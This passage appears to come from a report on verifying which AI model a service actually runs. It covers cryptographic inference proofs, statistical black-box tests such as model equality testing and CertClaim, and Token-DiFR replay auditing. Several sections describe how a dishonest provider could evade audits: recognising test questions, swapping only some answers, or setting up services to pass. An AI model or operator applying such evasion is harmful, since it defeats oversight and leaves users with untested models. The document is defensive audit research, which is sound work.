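A provider that claimed a total of 18 would have to send a different line in step 1, such as 8 + 2x. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so at a random x the false line almost certainly gives a false value, here 16 instead of 12. The provider then has to support 16 with another false line, and the commitment exposes the false claim in step 3. Real proofs draw their random numbers from an enormous range, so picking the x where the lines meet is practically impossible.

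The example with four numbers took two rounds, and a million numbers would take only 20. As in the Princeton protocols, the provider must commit before learning the random choice. In practice, the random choices come from a hash of everything sent so far instead of from the customer, so the provider can prepare the whole proof alone. For operations that are not sums, such as exponentials, the provider proves that every input-output pair it used appears in an agreed table.

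Checking a proof takes much less computation than producing one. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that for a 16,384-token text and a model with 32 billion parameters, the provider has to account for about 600 billion intermediate values and 700 billion table entries.

### Proving times from 2024 to 2026

South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds, more than 46 minutes, to prove one token from a toy language model with 250,000 parameters. The key for making the proofs took up 219 gigabytes. Other groups were already working with much larger models. *DiFR* (2025) cites two of their systems, a general-purpose compiler and the specialized zkLLM, and estimates that zkLLM would take about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, assuming a separate proof for every token. Newer systems prove a whole text at once. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, cut the time to prove one pass of GPT-2, a small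 model from 2019, to about 22 seconds.

| Year | System | Model | Time to prove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 s per token |
| 2024 | zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | 803 s for one pass over 2,048 tokens |
| 2025 | General-purpose compiler | Llama 2, 7 billion | 2,646 s per token |
| 2025 | zkGPT | GPT-2 | 21.8 s for one pass |
| 2026 | Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens |
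| 2026 | Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | About 0.02 s per token |
| 2026 | FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | 58.8 s for the next token after a 1,024-token prompt |

The systems differ in hardware, security and what they prove, so their times can't be used to rank them, but the trend is clear enough. In 2026, Sable and Attestable each generated proofs for models of more than 30 billion parameters on a single GPU, at roughly 40 to 50 tokens a second. Xia and colleagues take the Attestable figure from the developer's announcement, while Solberg has published Sable's code and measurements in full.

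Proving a text with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, or about $1.56 per 100,000 tokens. The 2025 CPU enclave cost $5.80 for the same number of tokens, with a model a quarter of the size. The comparison is rough because Sable's token count includes both prompt and answer.

At these prices, proving an evaluation is practical because it happens once. A benchmark of 500 questions at 1,000 tokens each would take Sable about three hours and cost about $8, if short texts cost the same per token as long ones. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers a related case, in which an auditor picks a 512-token text and the developer proves how well a committed model predicts it. Proving the operations it covers takes from 16 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the weights takes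 about two more minutes per billion parameters, but the developer does this only once.

If proving every answer took 40 or 50 times as much computing power, the provider would have to charge for the extra computing, and most customers would probably rather use an enclave.

### What the fastest proofs leave out

Anthropic's FlashProve, described in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2, 2026), hides the weights of a very large model. Anthropic tested it on the released version of Llama 4 Maverick, which differs from the version LMArena's visitors had been voting on. Solberg reports that proof software used by mathematicians has checked the protocol's security, but not the program that implements it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times ordinary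 inference.

According to Solberg, FlashProve processes about 111 tokens a second on one GPU in batches of 24 texts. It checks far fewer, because by default each proof covers a 1,024-token text and checks only the one token that follows. A batch therefore takes nearly four minutes and checks 24 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. For a single request, *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a competing method, reports the 58.8 seconds in the table and about 21 seconds for the customer to verify the result.

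FlashProve also does not check sampling (the random choice among likely next tokens), and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short. Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops. It ties the random choices to a number from the customer, so a provider cannot generate ten answers and send the one it likes best.

But Sable is not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal all of a closed model's weights. Sable's proofs are also larger, at 135 megabytes for a 4,096-token text compared with about 19 for FlashProve. Sable is therefore best suited to an auditor checking a company that hosts an open model. A provider of a closed model would need something like FlashProve.

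Both systems also bring back the quantization problem. Ordinary inference uses floating-point numbers, so its results can change slightly with the hardware or with how many requests the server handles together. A proof requires one exact result, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's rate is between 91% and 93%, but it was measured on a different model and different texts. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic, but similar scores do not show that the versions refuse the same dangerous requests as the originals. If Larch's maker wanted to prove its answers, it would have to serve the whole-number version, and the auditor would have to test that version.

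## Testing a service from outside with chosen questions: the Berkeley audit of 2025

Without an enclave or proofs from the provider, customers and many auditors can only send prompts and read the replies. Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues examined, just one lets a customer check, without the provider's help, which model a service runs. It compares samples of text.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (April 2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how far such checks can be trusted when the provider has a motive to cheat. They considered a provider that charges for one model and secretly answers with a cheaper one, such as a quantized copy.

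They treated the audit as a hypothesis test. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the advertised model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the probability that the service does. The null hypothesis is that the provider is honest:

H₀: Q(y | x) = P(y | x) for every prompt x

The auditor rejects H₀ if the advertised model would be very unlikely to produce the replies. The false-alarm rate is the chance of rejecting H₀ when the service is honest, and auditors usually fix it in advance at 5% or 1%. The power is the chance of rejecting H₀ when the service is dishonest. An auditor who ignored the replies and accused one service in 20 at random would have a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 5%, so a test with that false-alarm rate and a power near 5% is worthless.

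### Asking the model what it is

The easiest check is to ask the model its name, but the Berkeley study found this weak. A provider can write any name into the system prompt, and a quantized copy will normally give the same name as the original. Models also get their own names wrong, which would make an honest provider appear to have swapped the model.

Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers, programs that read an answer and guess which of two models wrote it. When the two were an original model and its quantized copy, accuracy was close to 50%, no better than guessing. A single answer therefore carries almost no usable evidence of quantization, but an auditor might still detect it by pooling many answers. If a classifier were right 51% of the time over 10,000 answers, its score would be two standard errors above 50%.

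### Model equality testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) had already described a way to do this. The auditor draws several answers to each prompt from the service and the same number from a trusted copy of the model. The trusted answers are the template. If the models are the same, a service answer should resemble a trusted answer about as closely as two trusted answers resemble each other.

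To measure resemblance, the test lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where their tokens match. This count is called the kernel, k. The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = (average k between two trusted answers) + (average k between two service answers) − 2 × (average k between a trusted answer and a service answer)

Suppose the prompt asks for tomorrow's weather in two words, and the auditor draws four answers from each side:

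| Trusted copy | Service |
| --- | --- |
| cold rain | warm rain |
| cold rain | warm rain |
| cold rain | warm rain |
| cold wind | warm wind |

The four trusted answers form six pairs. Three pairs match in both words and three match only in "cold", so the average is 1.5 matching words per pair. The service answers also average 1.5. Of the 16 pairs with one answer from each side, ten match in the second word and six don't match at all, for an average of 0.625. The MMD is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 × 0.625 = 1.75.

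To judge whether 1.75 is large, the auditor shuffles the answers. There are 70 ways to divide eight answers into two labelled groups of four, and if both sides ran the same model, all 70 would be equally likely. Only the real division and the same division with the labels swapped score as high as 1.75. The p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, so an auditor who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate would reject the service. Real samples allow too many divisions to list, so the program tries a random selection.

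Now suppose the provider used the genuine model for one of the four requests, so that one "warm rain" becomes "cold rain". The MMD falls to 0.75. Ten of the 70 divisions give an MMD at least that high, so the p-value rises to 0.14. The auditor can no longer reject the service, although three of its four answers came from the wrong model.

Counting matches position by position can miss a difference between two models. If one model outputs "cold rain" or "warm wind" with equal probability and another outputs "cold wind" or "warm rain" with equal probability, the true MMD is zero, because each word appears in each position equally often for both models. A kernel that counts only identical answers would detect the difference, but it would need an enormous sample because long answers rarely repeat word for word.

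Gao and colleagues tested the method on five open models, using sets of 25 prompts that each asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage. The altered versions ran at lower precision or carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the wording. With an average of ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It was surprisingly good at detecting fine-tuning. When a model had been fine-tuned with one pass through 1,000 examples of computer code, the test detected the change in its Wikipedia continuations more than half the time.

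The researchers then audited 31 endpoints (one company's offer of one model) from nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as genuine, and 11 endpoints still failed. No single audit cost more than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, was. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed. The paper discloses this and says that the team shared nothing with any audited company before publication.)

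A failure means that the text differs, which does not necessarily make it worse. On a coding benchmark, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores.

### When the provider swaps only some answers

The 77.4% figure is for services that gave every answer with the altered model. A provider could instead send only some requests to the substitute. In the April 2025 version of the Berkeley paper, the power of model equality testing was close to 5% when 20% of requests went to the substitute.

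The formula for the MMD explains most of this drop. If the substitute's answers follow a distribution R, then Q = (1 − s)P + sR, and the discrepancy shrinks with the square of the share:

MMD(P, Q) = s² × MMD(P, R)

At s = 0.2, only 4% of the original discrepancy is left. The random error in the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of answers, so the auditor would need about 25 times as many, or 250 per prompt instead of ten. A provider that cheats this rarely gives up most of its savings, which may satisfy a customer worried about value for money. But a safety auditor cares about the fifth of users who get an untested model.

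Some services also return the probabilities of individual tokens, which carry more information than the text. According to Zhou and colleagues, the Berkeley team found that small numerical differences between machines running the claimed model make tests based on these probabilities unreliable.

Newer methods handle partial swaps better. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, which adapts its queries as replies come in. When a service diverted 30% of requests to another model, IRIS detected it 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. This result covers only pairs of models that differed by a minimum margin. If the auditor already had samples from the substitute, IRIS could also estimate the diverted share to within four percentage points.

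### Questions that give the audit away

Just as a provider can single out an auditor's account, it can recognize test questions and send them all to the advertised model. The replies then have the same distribution as an honest service's, so the test's power equals its false-alarm rate, however many questions the auditor asks. This is true of any test that judges a service only by its replies to those questions. If the provider recognizes only a fraction r of them, the share of swapped answers the auditor sees falls from s to s(1 − r), and the MMD is multiplied by a further (1 − r)².

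Cai and colleagues included an attack by a provider of this kind. Such a provider can easily recognize public benchmark questions, or a customer who sends the same Wikipedia passage ten times.

*CertClaim*, the proposal for checking coding agents, includes an experiment on how easily audits can be recognized. Given ten leaked audits, a simple classifier based on short runs of characters recognized at least 99.6% of audits built from invented programming tasks, while mistaking 1% of ordinary requests for audits. When the audit tasks were real bug reports from the software projects that other users were working on, it recognized at most 1.1%, about the rate expected by chance. Audits are therefore quite hard to recognize if their questions come from the same source as other users' questions.

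*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that avoids query patterns a provider could detect. The auditor can ask the service each question once, generate, say, 99 answers on a trusted copy of the model, and rank the service's answer among them by a numerical score. If the models are the same, all 100 ranks are equally likely, so the ranks should spread evenly over many different questions.

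#### Hiding the questions that count

In August 2026, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, proposed a cryptographic answer. To illustrate the danger, they cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then deleted the advertisements that those searches would find. Their protocol has three steps:

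1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of questions.
2. The provider answers all of them and commits to the answers with a cryptographic digest.
3. The auditor picks a random subset and fetches only those answers through private information retrieval, a technique for looking up entries in a database without revealing which ones.

Unlike the host in the Princeton neutron protocol, the provider never learns what the other side chose.

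The team worked this out for fairness audits of programs that give yes-or-no decisions. In an ordinary audit of 400 people, split evenly between two groups, a provider can hide a disparity of one percentage point by changing two decisions. The auditor can slip in a few check questions whose answers it already knows, for example from using the public service as a customer. With five check questions, and an 80% chance for each that the provider won't recognize it, the auditor would detect the two changes only about 2% of the time.

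If the 400 are hidden among 2,000, the provider can be 95% sure of passing by changing about 220 decisions, according to the paper's formula. The chance of detection rises to about 37%. But the formula gives a sufficient number of changes, not necessarily the smallest, so a careful cheat could probably pass with fewer.

The protocol needs the provider's cooperation, and it is less useful for checking which model customers get. A provider could run all 2,000 questions through the advertised model at little cost and still serve customers a cheaper one. Only check questions the auditor had asked undercover would reveal this, so the auditor still needs questions that look ordinary.

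### Telling honest changes from substitution

Equality tests can also flag honest providers, because they too change how they run a model. When IRIS compared providers that offered the same model, it flagged 14 of 15 pairs for differences in quantization or low-level software. The differences were real, but a test that flags nearly every pair is little help in identifying a dishonest provider.

Fingerprinting tolerates more differences because it only picks out the known model that the answers most resemble. Zhou and colleagues report that one such tool, LLMmap, can distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges, even when the system prompt is unknown. But a quantized or retrained copy usually still resembles its original more than any other known model, so it can pass as the original.

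*KBF* (2026) builds fingerprints from questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where its answers, including wrong ones, tend to be stable and to differ from those of cheaper models. Across 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions and wrongly rejected none of the 16 honest controls. (With only 16 controls, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.)

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, distinguishes partial substitution from permitted changes by how each affects a batch of answers. A permitted change, such as a higher temperature, makes the whole batch somewhat more or less typical of the model. Partial substitution leaves most answers unaffected but adds a few that would be atypical under any permitted setting. The company reports that the method detects low rates of substitution with few queries and limits false alarms across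 a range of honest providers.

#### Listing what the provider may change

*CertClaim* calls for an explicit list of permitted configurations. The auditor runs the genuine model in each one to learn how an honest service behaves, and rejects the service being tested only if its behaviour matches none of them.

Suppose Larch's maker also sells a coding agent and may run it with reasoning on or off. The auditor collects two kinds of evidence and computes a p-value for each configuration:

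| Evidence | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the agent works through coding tasks | 0.40 | 0.001 |
| Answers to separate test questions | 0.001 | 0.30 |

Each kind of evidence fits one of the permitted configurations, so an auditor who judged the rows separately would clear the service. But an honest service stays in one configuration throughout the audit, and neither column fits both rows. *CertClaim* takes the smallest p-value in each column and doubles it, because there are two kinds of evidence. The result is 0.002 for both columns, well below 0.05, so the auditor rejects the service. In the experiments, this rule detected a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B in every audit where the copy ran in a permitted configuration, while judging the kinds of evidence separately detected it in two-thirds of them.

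The list of configurations matters more than the quality of the evidence. The researchers falsely accused 68.6% of honest Qwen3.5-27B services when they compared them with the default configuration alone, and 1.4% when they used the full list. Collecting more data made the comparison with the default alone worse. On the open models, the average rate of false accusations from the coding tasks rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as the audit grew fourfold, because a larger sample makes a harmless difference easier to detect.

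They also retested earlier methods in up to 18 combinations of model, agent software and tasks. The table counts the combinations in which a method's false-accusation rate was statistically compatible with the 5% limit:

| Method | Acceptable false accusations |
| --- | --- |
| Model equality testing | 1 of 18 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 0 of 13 |
| IRIS | 7 of 18 |
| LLMmap | 11 of 18 |
| *KBF* | 12 of 18 |
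| *CertClaim* | 18 of 18 |

*KBF*, for instance, wrongly flagged 67.5% of honest Qwen3.5-27B services that used a particular reasoning preset. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, since most were designed for plain APIs, where the customer controls the sampling settings and the prompt. It also comes from the developers of the winning method.

*CertClaim* scored a random substitute as more suspicious than a random honest service 99.2% of the time on average. When a provider diverted about a quarter of the traffic, *CertClaim* detected between 71% and 100% of cases, depending on the model, and at least 87% with four times as many tasks. It mostly missed blends in which up to a quarter of the weights' values came from an older version of the same model. These blends changed the agent's behaviour less than the permitted changes did.

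The list of permitted configurations needs more care in a safety audit than in a billing dispute. If the list allowed the prompt "Never refuse a medical question", Larch could use that prompt and still pass. The auditor would have to run the safety tests in every configuration on the list, or keep the list short.

#### Marks that the auditor plants

A provider can make the later check easier by helping in advance. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the reasoning summaries that some services show beside their answers. The auditor uses a secret key to pick a set of words for each model, then trains a small add-on that makes the model's summaries use those words slightly more often. Later, the auditor counts those words in a published summary.

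The method reliably detected swaps between model families and sizes. It defines a model by these two properties, so a change in numerical precision does not count as a substitution. It also checks only the summary, so a provider that produced summaries and answers separately could use the advertised model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer.

### Closed models

Most of these tests need a trusted source of answers from the genuine model. For an open model, the auditor can run the published weights. For a closed one, *CertClaim* uses the maker's own service as the reference, which works if the service being tested is a reseller's.

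Resellers need checking, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) shows in its study of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide access to well-known models. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, reports that the study found 17 of these services in use across 187 research papers, and that about 46% of the endpoints it tested failed a fingerprint check. Model equality testing on three of the services broadly agreed with the fingerprint results. One service's "GPT-5" gave answers that differed statistically from the official model's on mathematics and science questions. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that passing the test would not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

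When the suspect is the model's maker, an outsider has no independent copy to compare with. The auditor can save answers today and compare them with new ones in six months, as Facchini did with GPT-4.1. This can reveal a change but cannot show whether the first set came from the audited model. If Larch's maker had switched models the day before the auditor began collecting, the two sets would still match. Answers saved during the audit are a better baseline. A provider's terms of service may also restrict automated testing or the use of several accounts, which would rule out some of the ways an auditor could avoid being recognized.

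## Replaying a random sample of answers: Token-DiFR

A served model can differ from its reference without anyone meaning to cheat. Two sets of faults in 2025 are good examples.

Kimi K2 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and many other companies sell access to it. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot AI complained that performance varied between these vendors and that customers had no easy way to check it. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes the test Moonshot introduced in response. The tester sends a fixed set of prompts to a vendor and to Moonshot's own service, then compares when the model calls a tool and what it puts in the call. According to *DiFR*, some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity.

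Vendors can get such results without cheating. Moonshot's own service made 1,286 tool calls in reply to 4,000 test requests, all in the correct format. But an engineer who ran the published weights on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, called the first results "broken" in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* later traced many odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings, but also found subtler differences across many vendors. Moonshot's newer test suite takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers. It is mostly benchmarks, so it has the same weakness as an attribute test for warheads.

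In the other case, three separate faults degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude between early August and early September 2025. InfoQ (2025) reports that a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output of three models, one of them for nine days. A compiler bug disrupted the choice of tokens in Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Users saw odd characters and broken code. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company admitted it had taken too long to notice. Willison (2025) quotes its statement that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. The faults were in the infrastructure, so a hash of the weights would probably have matched throughout.

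An auditor can check for faults like these by replaying recorded answers on a trusted copy of the model and seeing whether that copy could have produced them.

### Why an exact match is too much to ask

The simplest replay, which reruns a prompt and rejects any answer that differs, fails because the same model can answer the same prompt in different ways. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. It got 80 different answers, even though it had set the temperature to zero so that the model always took the most likely token. As Chugh recounts in *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, all 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued one way and eight another.

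The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, it gets 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 each time. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up long sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the service is, which a customer can't see or control.

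In tests on five open models, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found in *MarginGate* that changing only the batch size altered between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens, usually where the leading candidates were almost tied. But one changed token can alter everything the model writes afterwards. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems was 0.48%. If each token is equally likely to change, fewer than a quarter of 300-token answers would come out identical at that rate. *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that batch size and hardware alone changed one reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9%, which could matter for an audit's results.

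Engineers can remove most of this variation. When Thinking Machines used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. Chu and colleagues restored identical answers on Llama-3.1-8B by recomputing only the near-ties, which made up 18.6% of the steps. With either method, an auditor who used the provider's exact hardware and software could require an exact match. But services often mix several types of GPU and serving software, so an auditor will usually have to tolerate small differences.

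### Scoring one token

*DiFR*, published by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues in November 2025, presents Token-DiFR (short for "token divergence from reference"), a method for checking recorded answers against a reference model. The auditor feeds the recorded prompt and answer to the reference model together, rather than having it write the answer again. At each position, the model computes its own choice of next token from the recorded text up to that point, so one difference doesn't disrupt the rest of the comparison. Processing existing text is also typically three to five times faster than generating it.

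The method also has to account for deliberate randomness in how tokens are chosen. At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, a number that is higher for more likely tokens. Many serving programs, including vLLM, add a random number to each logit and pick the token with the highest total. They draw the random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, so each token is picked with exactly the probability the model assigns it.

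The program generates these numbers from a starting value, the seed. An auditor who knows the seed can generate the same numbers and should then pick the same token as the provider, except where rounding tips a near-tie. The score for one token is:

δ = (ℓ[v] + T·g[v]) − (ℓ[c] + T·g[c])

Here v is the token the verifier would pick and c is the token the provider claims to have picked. The logit from the reference model is ℓ, the random number is g and the temperature is T. If v and c are the same token, δ is zero.

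Suppose the customer asks Larch whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets, and the model's vocabulary has only three tokens. The sampling temperature is 1.

| Token | Logit | Random number | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| no | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| ask | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The reference model picks "no". If the recorded answer is also "no", the score is 0. If it is "ask", the score is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it is "yes", the score is 1.8, which is much harder to explain by a harmless cause such as rounding. Without the seed, the auditor would know only that the model answers "yes" about 12% of the time, so a "yes" would not look suspicious.

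One token is still weak evidence. A quantized copy with logits of 1.1, 1.8 and 2.6 would pick "ask" and score 0.1, the same as a harmless rounding error. Token-DiFR therefore averages the scores of many tokens. It caps each score first so that a few extreme tokens can't dominate the average. A token that the sampling settings should have ruled out gets the maximum score.

### How many tokens it takes

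Karvonen and colleagues report their results as an AUC, or area under the curve. Take one batch of tokens at random from an altered service and one from an honest service. The AUC is the probability that the altered batch has the higher score. A useless test has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. These are the figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three open models they tested:

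| What was wrong with the service | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | 0.9776 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Working memory stored in 8 bits | 0.8317 | 0.9218 | 0.9786 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.5284 | 0.5561 | 0.6235 | 0.7688 |

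(The working memory, or KV cache, holds what the model has already computed about the text so far.)

An AUC covers every threshold, including ones that would flag many honest providers. When the researchers considered only thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of honest batches, the AUC for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens fell from 0.9993 to 0.977. With 1,000 tokens it was 1.0000 by either measure. This is a big improvement on the Berkeley classifiers, which barely beat guessing at detecting a quantized copy from a single answer, though the auditor here has the weights and the seed as well as the text.

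The seed also makes cheating harder. An auditor without it can still measure how likely the recorded tokens are, on average, under the reference model. But the researchers defeated that test by adjusting the altered model's temperature until the average matched the expected value, while Token-DiFR still detected the change. Even when the provider doesn't adjust the temperature, the test without the seed needs about five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect some changes, such as quantization.

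The team also simulated a fault a little like Anthropic's compiler bug. For 1% of tokens, the program picked at random from the leading candidates, ignoring their logits. Token-DiFR readily detected this in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the plain average did not detect the subtlest version, a random choice between the top two tokens, but a score that counted only the rare large deviations detected it with 10,000 tokens.

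#### Five public services

At temperature zero the formula doesn't depend on the random numbers, so an auditor can replay answers from an open model without the provider's help. In November 2025 the researchers did this with five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's scores were close to those of the 16-bit reference. SiliconFlow's were close to those of an 8-bit copy, which is what it advertised. The scores for Cerebras, DeepInfra and Hyperbolic were further away, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the gap. The researchers treat a high score as evidence of a different set-up, but not necessarily a worse one.

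A dishonest provider could pass this test by using the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero. To check ordinary traffic, the auditor needs the seeds and the provider's sampling procedure.

### Honest services on different hardware

In the matched set-up, where the auditor used the same GPUs and software as the provider, the test worked well on all three models. Mismatches made little difference for the two smaller models but a good deal for Qwen3-30B-A3B. This table shows how often provider and auditor picked the same token:

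| Set-up | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest, same GPU type and software | 99% | 99.9% |
| Honest, older GPU type | 99% | 97% |
| Honest, different serving software | 99% | 95% |
| 8-bit working memory | 97% | 96% |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 85% |

*DiFR* gives the typical match rate as over 98%. But for the larger model, an honest service on different software matched less often than one that had cut the precision of its working memory. The researchers left that software out of their main baseline because they considered the difference too large to accept as noise. When they included it, the 8-bit working memory became hard to detect. Even when they left the software out, they could not reliably detect the temperature change. They could detect 4-bit weights in every case.

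Designers of warhead tests also have to set a threshold, such as 4 for TRIS or 30 for the Princeton card. Because radioactive decay varies in a known way, the Princeton group could calculate how often a matching item would fail. GPU rounding errors have no such simple formula, so Karvonen and colleagues set the threshold by scoring services they know to be honest.

A threshold set this way depends on which services the auditor includes. If one of them runs the model poorly, a provider can lower its own quality to the same level and pass. If the auditor leaves out a type of GPU that an honest provider legitimately uses, that provider's answers may fail. An AI auditor can at least reduce the variation by copying the provider's set-up, whereas a warhead inspector can't make two warheads of the same type more alike.

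### Adding compressed activations

A token adds almost no evidence when the provider and auditor agree on it, and even a 4-bit copy of the model agrees with the reference on more than 90% of tokens. A companion method, Activation-DiFR, gets evidence from every token by comparing activations, the numbers a model computes internally to choose a token.

Each token has thousands of these numbers, too many to send with every answer. The provider therefore multiplies them by a random matrix that both sides know and sends the much shorter result, perhaps eight numbers. The auditor multiplies the reference model's activations by the same matrix and measures the distance between the two results. This multiplication roughly preserves distances, so a large difference between the activations still shows up as a large difference between the results.

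With this extra data, the AUC for 4-bit weights on Qwen3-30B-A3B reached 0.9997 after two tokens. On matching hardware, less than one byte per token was enough to detect even the 8-bit working memory. The provider doesn't need to share its seeds but must modify its serving software.

Activation-DiFR does not check how the provider chose the tokens. A provider could let an untested model write the answer, run the audited model over the finished text, and send activations that match perfectly. *DiFR* argues that this would save the provider nothing, because it would have to run the genuine model anyway. That partly addresses providers that want to cut costs, although processing a finished text takes less compute than writing one. It doesn't help a safety auditor, who needs to know whether an untested model wrote the answer, whatever the motive. For critical uses, *DiFR* recommends combining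 Activation-DiFR with Token-DiFR.

### How many answers to check

An auditor doesn't have to replay everything. Suppose a provider substitutes a share f of its answers, and a replay catches a substituted answer with probability d. Each randomly chosen answer then exposes the provider with probability fd. The provider escapes n independent checks with probability (1 − fd)ⁿ, so:

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ

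If the provider substitutes 1% of its answers and replaying a substituted answer always reveals it, the auditor must replay 299 randomly chosen answers to have a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. If the provider substitutes only 0.1%, the auditor needs 2,995 replays. If a replay catches a substituted answer only half the time, a share of 1% takes 598 replays. A 95% chance of detection takes about 3/(fd) replays, where f is the share of answers substituted and d is the chance that replaying a substituted answer reveals it.

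The size of the service makes practically no difference, so 299 checks work as well for a billion answers as for a million. A stock of warheads is small enough for its size to matter. If 10 of 1,000 warheads are fakes, again 1%, an inspector who never examines the same one twice has a 95% chance of finding a fake within 258 checks. That is fewer than 299 because each genuine warhead set aside makes the next one slightly more likely to be a fake. But 258 radiation measurements could take weeks, while replaying 2,995 answers of 300 tokens each would cost a few dollars at typical prices.

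Replay is also better than model equality testing at detecting rare substitution. Halving the share of swapped answers doubles the number of replays an auditor needs but quadruples the number of answers needed for an equality test.

#### False alarms

The formula ignores false alarms, which matter greatly when cheating is rare. If replay wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, 299 checks of an honest service have a 95% chance of producing at least one flag. This is the same as the chance of catching the cheat, so a single flag would be useless as evidence of cheating. To keep the risk of a false accusation at 5%, the false-alarm rate for each answer would have to be about 0.017%.

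The auditor could instead count the flags. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test would flag about 2% of answers from a provider that substituted 1% of them, compared with 1% from an honest provider. The auditor would need roughly 1,600 checks to tell the two apart with 95% reliability.

The published experiments don't show what d would be in practice, because every altered batch came entirely from one altered service. If only one answer in 100 is a substitute, the average over a large batch hardly changes, so the auditor has to judge each answer separately. An answer of several hundred tokens is usually long enough to reveal 4-bit weights, but with only ten tokens the AUC is 0.71.

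A provider might also substitute another model only for certain kinds of question. If Larch's maker used an untested model only for medical questions, and these made up one answer in 1,000, an auditor sampling all traffic would need 2,995 checks, but very few if they could sample medical questions alone.

### Committing to the log first

A random sample of real traffic contains no special test questions for the provider to recognize. But if the auditor simply asked for answer number 4,817, the provider could run that prompt through the audited model before handing over the result. The provider therefore has to commit to its log before anyone draws the sample. Larch's maker could do this every day:

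1. For each answer, it records the full prompt, the answer, the seed, the sampling settings and the name of the snapshot, and adds random padding to keep the entry secret, as on the Princeton card.
2. It builds a hash tree over the entries and publishes the root hash.
3. The auditor picks entries at random, in a way the provider could not have predicted.
4. The provider reveals those entries, along with the hashes that connect each one to the root. For a million entries, that means 20 hashes each.
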